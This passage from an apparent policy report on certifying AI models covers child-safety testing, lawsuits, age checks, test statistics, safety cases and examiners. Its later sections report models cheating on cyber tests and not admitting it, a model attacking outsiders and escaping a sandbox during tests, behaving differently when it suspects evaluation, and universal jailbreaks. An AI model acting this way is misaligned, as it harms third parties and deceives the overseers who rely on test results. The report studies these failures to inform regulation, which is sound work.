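Examiners have almost no biological attacks to learn from, but evidence on child safety is much easier to find because teenagers already use chatbots in large numbers. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that nearly one in five American teenagers and young adults uses AI for mental health advice.

### Why some advocates would begin with children

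Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in 2026 that he would start with child safety because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He put support among both Republicans and Democrats at about 95 percent. Once the law treated AI like other industries, he said, legislators could add national-security standards, such as a ban on selling models that can teach terrorists to make bioweapons.

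Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, gave the committee a practical reason, also recorded by openparliament.ca. Testers have no customers until a law requires tests, and legislators hesitate to require tests that nobody is equipped to run. Child-safety testing could be a first step out of this deadlock, as could requiring developers to state a system's purpose so that someone can assess whether the system is fit for it.

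Some of this precedent would carry over. A child-safety law could establish that a company must produce evidence before it sells an AI product. It would also create paid work for testers and give an agency practice in writing test procedures and defending them in court.

Expertise in testing for child safety would not carry over to biological risks, since a psychologist who can judge a conversation with a distressed teenager cannot judge advice on growing a virus. If a chatbot gives children bad advice, the company can correct it and protect every child who uses it afterwards. An agency could therefore reasonably let companies release such products and fix them later, but it would be dangerous to treat a model that helps people build weapons the same way. Near-universal support for protecting children also doesn't show that the same voters would delay a model over a biological risk that experts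 dispute. Congress might even pass a children's law and consider AI dealt with.

The deadlock Aguirre describes has also partly eased. Mock and colleagues list six other safety tests that cover minors, each with 299 to 1,283 items. Testers evidently developed these without waiting for a law, but no law specifies which test matters or requires a company to pass it.

### Self-harm and emotional dependence in long conversations

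The most serious complaints about chatbots concern conversations that become harmful gradually. A teenager may mention suicide only indirectly, refuse to talk to a parent, and come to rely on the chatbot instead of other people.

In 2025 the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten chatbots with fictional teenagers who proposed harmful ideas. The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, or 32 percent. All ten opposed a teenager's wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, a danger that takes some clinical judgement to recognise.

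SAFE-Teen is a much larger test of the same kind. Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17. A language model plays the teenager for up to 20 exchanges. At chosen points, the software copies the conversation and continues each copy differently. For example, the teenager agrees to tell a parent in one copy and refuses in another. Mock and colleagues ran 983 such versions on 18 chatbots, with and without a hidden instruction that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put safety first. A second language model graded the 32,555 conversations against 22 criteria.

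| What the chatbot had to handle | Failure rate without the instruction | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Requests for help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Self-harm | About 75% | About 75% |

The instruction was most effective at reducing behaviour it explicitly discouraged. It did not make the chatbots better at noticing an indirect sign of suicide risk, and missing such a sign is probably the failure a parent would most want to prevent.

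Failure rates also depended on how the teenager behaved. Without the instruction, failure rates on mental-health diagnosis and substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal. When the teenager declined outside help, the failure rate on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instruction and 1.6 points with it. A test that stopped after one answer would miss these increases.

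However, the headline rate of 43.3 percent would make a poor pass mark. A chatbot fails a criterion in a scenario if it fails in any version of that scenario, so adding versions can raise the rate but never lower it. The comparison of teenagers who accepted and declined help counted the versions separately, and its failure rates without the instruction were 19.9 and 23.7 percent. A regulator would have to choose a counting rule before setting a limit.

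The grading also needs work. The automated judge matched the majority of clinicians 91 percent of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies where the judge and the clinicians rated the chatbot's answer, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clinicians found the simulated teenagers realistic, but no actual teenagers checked them.

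The test is better at comparing chatbots. Without the instruction, failure rates ranged from 14.0 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap too wide for the judge's errors alone to explain. The test would therefore suit a published rating, like the stars NHTSA gives new cars, better than a legal limit.

Independent ratings of finished products already exist. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, rated Google's Gemini "high risk" for children and teenagers in 2025. Its reviewers use the app as a young user would and try any parental controls, which a test through a programming interface leaves out. But companies can ignore the ratings, which rest partly on the reviewers' judgement. Common Sense has also worked with OpenAI, whose products it rates.

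### Unsuitable material

Exposure to violent, sexual or otherwise unsuitable material is the easiest of these harms to test for, since an examiner can ask a question as a child would and judge the reply. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had researchers pose as 13-year-olds and send ChatGPT 60 prompts on topics such as drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. The group judged 53 percent of 1,200 replies harmful.

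*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers several categories of risk to children, found failure rates from 2.3 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4. The researchers ran the whole benchmark three times, and failure rates varied much more between models than between runs. All seven models failed on the same three prompts.

American car-safety standards must be practicable, and the best result here suggests that a 5 percent limit on such a test would meet that requirement. Choosing the questions would be harder. A description of a battle that suits a 16-year-old's history homework may frighten a seven-year-old, and families disagree about what children should read. Film classification boards deal with this by setting different limits for different ages, and an AI standard could do the same.

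Simulating younger children is also difficult. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, had a language model play children aged 7 to 11 who ask follow-up questions over five turns. Human reviewers rated 70 of 100 sampled questions clearly child-like and 4 not child-like at all. Such questions are good enough for finding faults in a chatbot, but a company that failed a compulsory test would have grounds to dispute some of them.

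A model can also get a low failure rate by refusing everything, but a child who asks whether an uncle's behaviour is normal needs an answer and a way to get help. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) therefore asked child-safety experts to evaluate chatbot replies. In some conversations, a researcher played the child and ran each scenario several times to see how the replies changed with what the child typed. A standard could score useful answers separately from harmful ones, as SecureBio's biology test does.

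### Images that testers may not create

SAFE-Teen's criterion on romantic and sexual boundaries covers sexual conversation with a young user. Testing whether an image model can produce sexual images of children is legally difficult, because in many countries a test that produces one would be a crime. In Britain, making or possessing such an image is an offence even if AI generated it. American law also forbids realistic computer-generated images of this kind and has no general exemption for a company testing its own model.

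Developers can test indirectly for the risk that a model will produce sexual images of children. They can search the training data for known abuse images, check that the model refuses written requests, and test whether it can produce sexual images of adults. A model that can draw both children and adult nudity may be able to combine them, but nobody can lawfully check this by trying to generate such images.

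The need for child-safety testing is growing. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The factsheet's percentage increase implies that there were 13 in 2024. The IWF says it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

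In November 2025, the British government announced a solution in which ministers would authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). A group of experts would oversee the work, prevent illegal images from leaking and support researchers distressed by what they saw (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025).

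Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create the scheme by making regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The regulations could also set conditions and fees for authorisation and allow it to be withdrawn. The power came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made the regulations yet, and testers will not have this defence until they do. A new offence of making or possessing an AI tool designed to produce abuse images had not come into force by late August.

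Even when the scheme starts, section 111 will permit tests but not require them, so a developer will be free to avoid finding out what its model can do. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

Compulsory testing would still leave a gap because, according to the factsheet, offenders take ordinary models and train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. One web page linked to such models of 128 named victims. An examiner would therefore also have to find out how easily someone could adapt an open-weight model in this way. The pass mark, at least, is not in dispute, since nobody argues that any such images are acceptable.

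### Lawsuits and chatbot laws

American families and state governments have mostly gone to court without waiting for a test. One of the first cases concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a chatbot companion service. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that Character.AI has settled and that courts have refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Florida sued OpenAI in June.

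On 14 October 2026, eight more states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses them together with five new private suits. The states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, including claims to parents. Their evidence includes the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company gave its app. Tech Justice Law (2026), the group behind several of the private suits, says one concerns the death of a 15-year-old. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

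The state suits treat an age rating somewhat like a carmaker's declaration that a vehicle meets the standards. But no standard defines what a chatbot must do to qualify for a 13+ label, so nine state courts may each have to decide, and they may disagree.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies include OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry. Such a study imposes no penalties, but its findings can lead to enforcement. The answers would help anyone writing a standard, because the companies know far more than outsiders about how their own tests compare with what happens in use.

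California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027 they must report yearly on how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

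None of these duties requires the chatbot to pass a test. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to undergo regular independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure that again included independent child-safety audits. In Congress, a version of the Kids Online Safety Act that the Senate passed in 2024 would have required large platforms to publish yearly reports based on outside audits. That bill was written with social media in mind and did not become law. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would instead ban companion chatbots for minors. A ban would not require regulators to measure a chatbot's safety, but it would depend entirely on age checks.

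Britain is trying to bring more chatbots under its existing regulator. The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the internet but may not cover one that only writes its own answers. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announces a consultation, opened on 8 December, on extending the act. Providers of the newly covered chatbots would have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including material that encourages suicide, or face fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

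### Why frequent harm suits the car rules

Suppose a chatbot badly fails a young user in one conversation out of 100,000. At ten million conversations a day, that is 100 failures a day. Before release, an examiner would need about 300,000 ordinary conversations without a single failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was no higher than that.

Focusing on risky conversations makes this more manageable. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a risk such as self-harm, and the chatbot fails in one in 100 of those, the overall rate is again one in 100,000. About 300 risky conversations without a failure would then be enough. SAFE-Teen ran roughly 900 per chatbot with the safety instruction and 900 without it, so a test of this size is feasible, provided the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

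After release, the company can monitor real use instead of simulating it. If its monitoring caught only a tenth of the 100 daily failures, it would still see about 70 a week, enough to notice within days that an update had made things worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the model had started to flatter users excessively. The company's tests before release had looked good, but users noticed the problem almost at once.

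The American car rules rely on this kind of evidence, and most of those rules have a workable equivalent for apps. A company would declare that its app met the government's standards, and inspectors would check by opening accounts as 13-year-olds. The company would also send in incident reports and complaint figures. If a feature proved dangerous, the regulator could order the company to withdraw it.

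If failures were corrected only after release, children would be harmed first. Some failures, such as giving a suicidal teenager instructions for suicide or producing sexual images of a child, are grave enough to justify a check before release. That check could be short, because it would cover only the worst failures and leave the rarer and subtler ones to monitoring.

### Age checks and privacy

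A chatbot can give a teenager extra protection only if it identifies the user as a teenager, whereas a car's crash test doesn't depend on identifying the occupants. Based on SAFE-Teen's results, if an age check missed one teenager in five, the overall failure rate would be 0.8 × 24.9 + 0.2 × 43.3, or about 28.6 percent, compared with 24.9 percent for a perfect check. Most failures would therefore come from the chatbots rather than the age check. For romantic and sexual boundaries, though, the same check would nearly double the failure rate, from 5 to about 9 percent.

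Existing age checks can miss many children. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on recordings of children under 13, since young children tend to talk to AI instead of typing. The models classified the children as over 13 in 2.5 to 42.5 percent of responses. In one case, connecting software encoded the recordings twice without warning, and a model then estimated that children aged 5 to 10 were in their thirties and forties and gave false explanations. A laboratory test of the model alone would not have revealed that fault, so Stewart and colleagues recommend evaluating the whole chain of software.

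Checking identity documents would be more accurate, but every adult would have to show one too, and the company would hold more sensitive data. The state lawsuits show the difficulty for developers, since they accuse OpenAI both of failing to check whether users are children and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Some duties under California's SB 243 apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that avoids finding out has fewer of them. From 2027, another California law will require operating systems to pass a user's age range to apps. This should make it harder for operators to claim they didn't know, although the age range will depend on what someone entered when setting up the device.

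Monitoring has a similar drawback. The British government points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm hard for parents and regulators to find. To find it, software and sometimes people must read conversations that teenagers thought were private. Mock and colleagues cite research in which adolescents often feared that telling a professional about self-harm would lead to a call to their parents. If teenagers expected a chatbot to alert their parents too, some would stop mentioning self-harm, and the company would record fewer failures even though no child was safer. Companies could limit this problem by giving regulators counts of failures instead of transcripts, and by contacting parents only in an emergency.

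### Disputed causes and unfinished products

The cause of a suicide is usually harder to establish than the cause of a car crash, which investigators can usually reconstruct. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and the people most likely to confide in a chatbot may already be at the greatest risk. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company replied in court that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents say that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about methods. Even if all of these statements are true, a jury would still have to decide what caused his death.

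A safety regulator can avoid some of this argument. NHTSA can order a recall by showing that a brake defect creates an unreasonable risk, without proving that it caused a particular death. An AI regulator could similarly act on transcripts showing that a chatbot repeatedly gave suicidal teenagers information about methods, whatever happened to them afterwards. It would need outcome data only to decide which lesser failures deserved a rule. Emotional dependence is the hardest of these to judge, because researchers do not yet know how common it is among teenagers or how it affects them in the long run.

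Much of the danger also arises in the finished product. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, calls for measures beyond model-level safeguards, including age checks, safer design, disclosure of incidents, and proof of consent before AI depicts a real person. It also found that AI systems often harmed children who had never used them. Parental controls on a girl's own phone, for example, don't stop her classmates from making a fake nude image of her.

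SAFE-Teen supports the same conclusion. A single hidden instruction, which an app's maker would normally write, cut the overall failure rate by more than two fifths. Approving the model alone would therefore give parents little information about a talking toy or companion app built on it. The standard would have to apply to whoever offers the product to children, including small companies that rent a model. American car law already divides responsibility this way, with tyre makers certifying their tyres and carmakers certifying the whole vehicle. But unlike a tyre maker, an AI developer can change its product overnight after customers have built on it, so it would have to warn them in time to repeat their tests.

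## How far test results can be trusted when capabilities are poorly understood

Regulators have to rely on tests before release for catastrophic risks, because a correction afterward may come too late. But nobody knows everything a frontier model can do when it is released, and users keep finding new abilities for months as they write better instructions and connect better tools. The main technical objection to certifying these models is that an examiner can't vouch for abilities nobody has found yet.

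An examiner can still certify a narrower result, such as that a model with certain tools and a certain amount of computing time failed a task in all 300 attempts. The dispute is over how much a regulator can conclude from that.

### Why a score is a minimum

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the examiner did not try hard enough to bring it out. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, measured how much that effort affects results. They gave models far more tokens than usual, let them summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and let them submit answers repeatedly.

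| Benchmark | Usual limit per attempt (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
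| HealthBench, medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The cyber results matter more to a regulator. On 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so how high they would have scored with more tokens is unknown.

Newer models generally made better use of high token limits, so a regulator that kept the same limit every year would underestimate each generation by more than the last. Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. A hacker gets this feedback immediately, because an exploit either works or fails, while someone growing a virus may wait days. A test with instant feedback is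 therefore realistic for cyber risk but may exaggerate biological risk.

The best remedy is to report a curve instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend plotting performance against computing effort and comparing models at equal budgets. They call the remaining growth weak if ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point. A regulator could turn this into a stopping rule by having examiners double the budget until a doubling adds less than 0.3 points. None of the ten models met that condition on the capture-the-flag challenges. Even a flat curve proves only that using more tokens in this way has stopped helping, since a new tool could make scores rise again.

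Examiners also have to decide which attacker's effort to imitate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework under which elicitation should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model. The review credits the developer for this but recommends that it specify those resources. A government could spend thousands of times more than a petty criminal, so a standard would have to specify the attacker.

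A test score shows a model's minimum capability only if the model achieved it without cheating. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI found that all five models it examined broke the rules of its cyber tests, and that most did not admit it when questioned. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may have missed some. Developers can also inflate scores by training models on a benchmark's questions.

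Fresh questions would help, but they can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the head of the testing company EquiStamp says a harder version of one cyber benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Forty of them would cost $2 million to $4 million, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

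### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An examiner therefore needs 300 clean trials to support a claim that the failure rate is no more than one in 100, and three million to support a claim of no more than one in a million. If the model fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, and the one-in-a-million claim requires 4.7 million trials.

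Millions of trials are feasible for short conversations, but not for laboratory work or cyber exercises that take hours. At one cent per conversation, three million trials would cost $30,000.

Aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours, and supporting that limit by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without one. Aircraft engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of parts. Nobody can do this for an AI model, because its weights do not divide into such parts.

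Such a calculation might work for the safeguards around a model. If the model's refusals, a filter and an account monitor each missed one harmful request in 1,000, and did so independently, only one in a billion would get past all three. But if one way of disguising requests worked against all three, every request disguised that way would get through.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is false when attackers search for failures. Suppose 99.9 percent of requests take ordinary forms, and a safeguard fails on one in a million of them. The other 0.1 percent take an unusual form, and the safeguard fails on one in ten of those. The average failure rate is about one in 10,000, but an attacker who discovers the unusual form will get through one time in ten. More random trials would only measure the average more precisely.

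As with cyber safeguards, the time a skilled team needs to break in is a better measure than a pass-or-fail result. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that every system AISI tested could still be bypassed. But the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A pass-or-fail test would have missed that improvement. Several hours is still not long for a determined group, and once someone publishes a jailbreak, others may need almost no effort to use it. A standard should therefore set how much effort the first break-in must take.

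### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl's certification scheme, published in April 2026, tries to support aviation's one-in-a-billion figure with far fewer trials. It is easiest to follow for a camera that recognises pedestrians:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and alter it slightly at random, many times.
2. Each time, record how much confidence the network gives to its favourite wrong answer.
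3. Check whether these confidence scores follow a bell curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to count as a failure, even if that never happened in the sample.
5. Repeat this for many pictures, average the results, and add a margin for sampling error.

The fourth step needs fewer trials because it assumes that the curve is still accurate for events too rare to observe. The evidence for this assumption comes from much more common failures. In one check on typing errors, the method estimated that a language model would withstand them 94.44 percent of the time, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. The estimate is impressively close, but its error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a probability of one in a billion.

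The margin in the last step creates another difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. They point out that developers can work out the required number of samples in advance, but they do not give the number. For a limit of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, even if every picture had an estimated failure rate of zero, it is:

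n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures

A computer that checked a billion pictures a second would need about 73 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, but their scheme's guarantee depends on it.

The scheme works less well for chatbots than for cameras. When the input contains random typing errors, a language model's confidence scores often do not follow a bell curve, and Levy and Perl accept that the method then cannot support a formal certificate. They suggest narrowing the kind of input until the scores do. A chatbot also writes long answers instead of choosing from a short list, so it is often unclear which wrong answer it is most likely to give.

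The most useful part for a regulator is the requirement that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. Examiners could then measure a frontier model's failure rate by counting failures directly, down to about one in a million for short conversations. A certificate based on this test would cover only accidental failures.

### When a model suspects a test

Examiners also need to know whether a model behaves the same way outside a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) cites Anthropic as saying that such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

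A safety test could fail a model that is safe in use, as well as pass one that is not. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises Anthropic for giving little estimate of how much, or in which direction, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour.

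Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which makes it harder to tell whether they have improved. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in reconstructions of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during an AISI test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of their training or because they recognised the test.

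The best remedy is to check test results against real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. But that evidence is available only after people start using the model, so it is more useful for a staged release than for a single approval. A regulator could let a small group of customers use a model first, compare the model's behaviour with the test results, and then decide on wider access.

Examiners should not excuse a model's bad behaviour just because the model thought the situation was artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence that training has failed to make the model act as intended.

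### Dangers that are not on the list

A fixed set of tests covers only the dangers that someone has thought of. The July incident was discovered by luck, because AISI was measuring hacking skill, not whether the model would attack strangers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Scoring only whether the model had captured the flag would have missed all nine.

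Loss of control is the hardest risk to test for. It means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. An examiner would have to find out whether the model could get around its controls, whether it would try, and whether anyone would notice in time. Whether it would try may depend on circumstances that no test reproduces, and detection depends more on the company than on the model. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and nobody can safely stage one, so test results cannot be checked against a real case.

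Testers who only question a model could also pass one that would act harmfully. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

Existing tests are partial, and none is generally agreed on. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate or shown that behaviour in the sandbox predicts how a model would behave if it ran a company's computers. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.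 The company acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

The best available remedy is to reserve part of every examination for open-ended testing. Skilled auditors would try to make the model misbehave in ways they had not planned, read records of its work, and turn whatever they found into new tests. In November, the non-profit Transluce announced a narrower exercise in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

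Auditors can roughly estimate how much such a search has missed. Suppose they record 200 problems, ten of which are of a kind they saw only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent, of the next problems they find will be of a new kind. A high figure is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one is less conclusive, because the estimate applies only if auditors keep searching the same model in the same way, and it doesn't measure how serious the missed problems are.

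### Which models to test

Thorough examinations are expensive, so a law needs a way to choose which models must have one. Most laws use training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A common approximation for a language model is:

Training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 16 trillion tokens would take 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just above the threshold, although its abilities would be almost the same. Both versions would be well below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53.

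The alternative is to measure what a model can do, but that has its own errors.

| Threshold | Dangerous models it can miss | Less dangerous models it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Small models that learned from a larger model's answers; models that become much better with more time per task | Large models with little skill at hacking or biology |
| Tested capability | Models that examiners elicited poorly; models with abilities that no test covers | Models that cheated or trained on the test questions |

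The AISI token results support Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds, since a user can make a model more capable by giving it ten times as many tokens, without changing its training compute.

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose rules for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They would count a model as frontier if it met either kind of threshold. They anticipate that researchers might avoid the capability threshold by not claiming to have found anything dangerous, so their rules would apply to any paper that reports a test for certain dangerous capabilities, whatever the result.

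A law with the same trigger would discourage companies from testing. A better law would require a short set of tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold and use the results to determine which models need a full examination. Some small developers would have to pay for tests that found nothing. The regulator would also need the power to call in a model below the threshold, a power the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission.

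### Written arguments instead of pass marks

If no test score can show that a model is safe, regulators could require the developer to submit a safety case. This is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for every step. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

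In a safety case for loss of control, a developer might argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe while it works inside the company because it lacks the skill to escape, because security and monitoring would stop it, or because its training has made it unlikely to try. An argument from lack of skill requires tests that draw out the model's full abilities, and it becomes harder to make as models improve. To rely on monitoring, the developer would have to show that skilled testers had tried to get past it and failed. An argument from training depends mainly on tests of behaviour, so it is weaker if the model recognises that it is being tested.

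A safety case suits a technology without an agreed pass mark because the developer has to state its assumptions, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest one. It can also combine evidence about the model and the company's security, which a test score cannot do.

However, whoever writes a safety case wants approval and may look only for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

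Long arguments can also seem stronger than they are. If a case depends on five independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77 percent. Updating an earlier assessment saves work and makes changes easy to see, but any mistake in the earlier version carries over. Anthropic presented its assessment of Mythos 5.2's alignment risk as this kind of update, according to Mowshowitz.

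A regulator could reduce these problems by having a separate team write the strongest case against release. It could also require the developer to say in advance which findings would make it withdraw its claim. Someone must still decide whether the developer's argument is good enough, and competent reviewers may disagree.

### Whether anyone can repeat the tests

Reviewers can judge a safety case properly only if they can check the tests behind it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI research, in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Another laboratory can usually rerun an ordinary image-recognition experiment, but a developer that reports that outside testers found no biological uplift above its threshold almost never publishes the test procedure or its reasons for choosing that threshold.

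When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed more than most developers do. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI and another British research group carried out independent evaluations. But outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted key parts of the risk assessment and relied substantially on its own methods.

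Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues would therefore link the strength of a claim to how much its authors disclose:

- If authors publish the questions, code, scoring rules and model version, the paper can make the claim at full strength.
- If publication would be dangerous, approved reviewers can examine the material in private, and the paper can make a strong but qualified claim.
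- If nobody outside may see the material, the authors can mention the result as background but cannot use it to show that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

This is a sensible principle, and a regulator could apply it more easily than a conference can. A conference has to find volunteers whom a company will trust with its secrets, but a regulator could employ staff with security clearance and require the company to show them everything. If the company still withheld the evidence, the regulator could treat the safety claim as unproven.

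## Who would examine the models

A regulator that can demand all of a developer's evidence still needs people who can judge it. They could be government employees, licensed private evaluators, or the developer's own staff, whom the regulator authorises to act on its behalf. American aviation regulators have used manufacturers' staff this way for decades.

| | Government agency | Licensed private evaluators | Developer's staff acting for the regulator |
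|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows classified threats, but struggles to match industry pay | Deep but narrow, since most specialise | Know the model best |
| Access | Whatever the law grants | Whatever the developer allows, unless the law grants more | Nearly complete |
| Independence | Takes no fees from developers, but politicians can lean on it | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Weak, because the developer controls their careers |
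| Speed | Slow to hire, so models may have to queue | Quick to start, but few in number | Fastest |
| Cost | Public money or a levy | Roughly $300,000 to more than $1 million per audit | Lowest for the regulator |

### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

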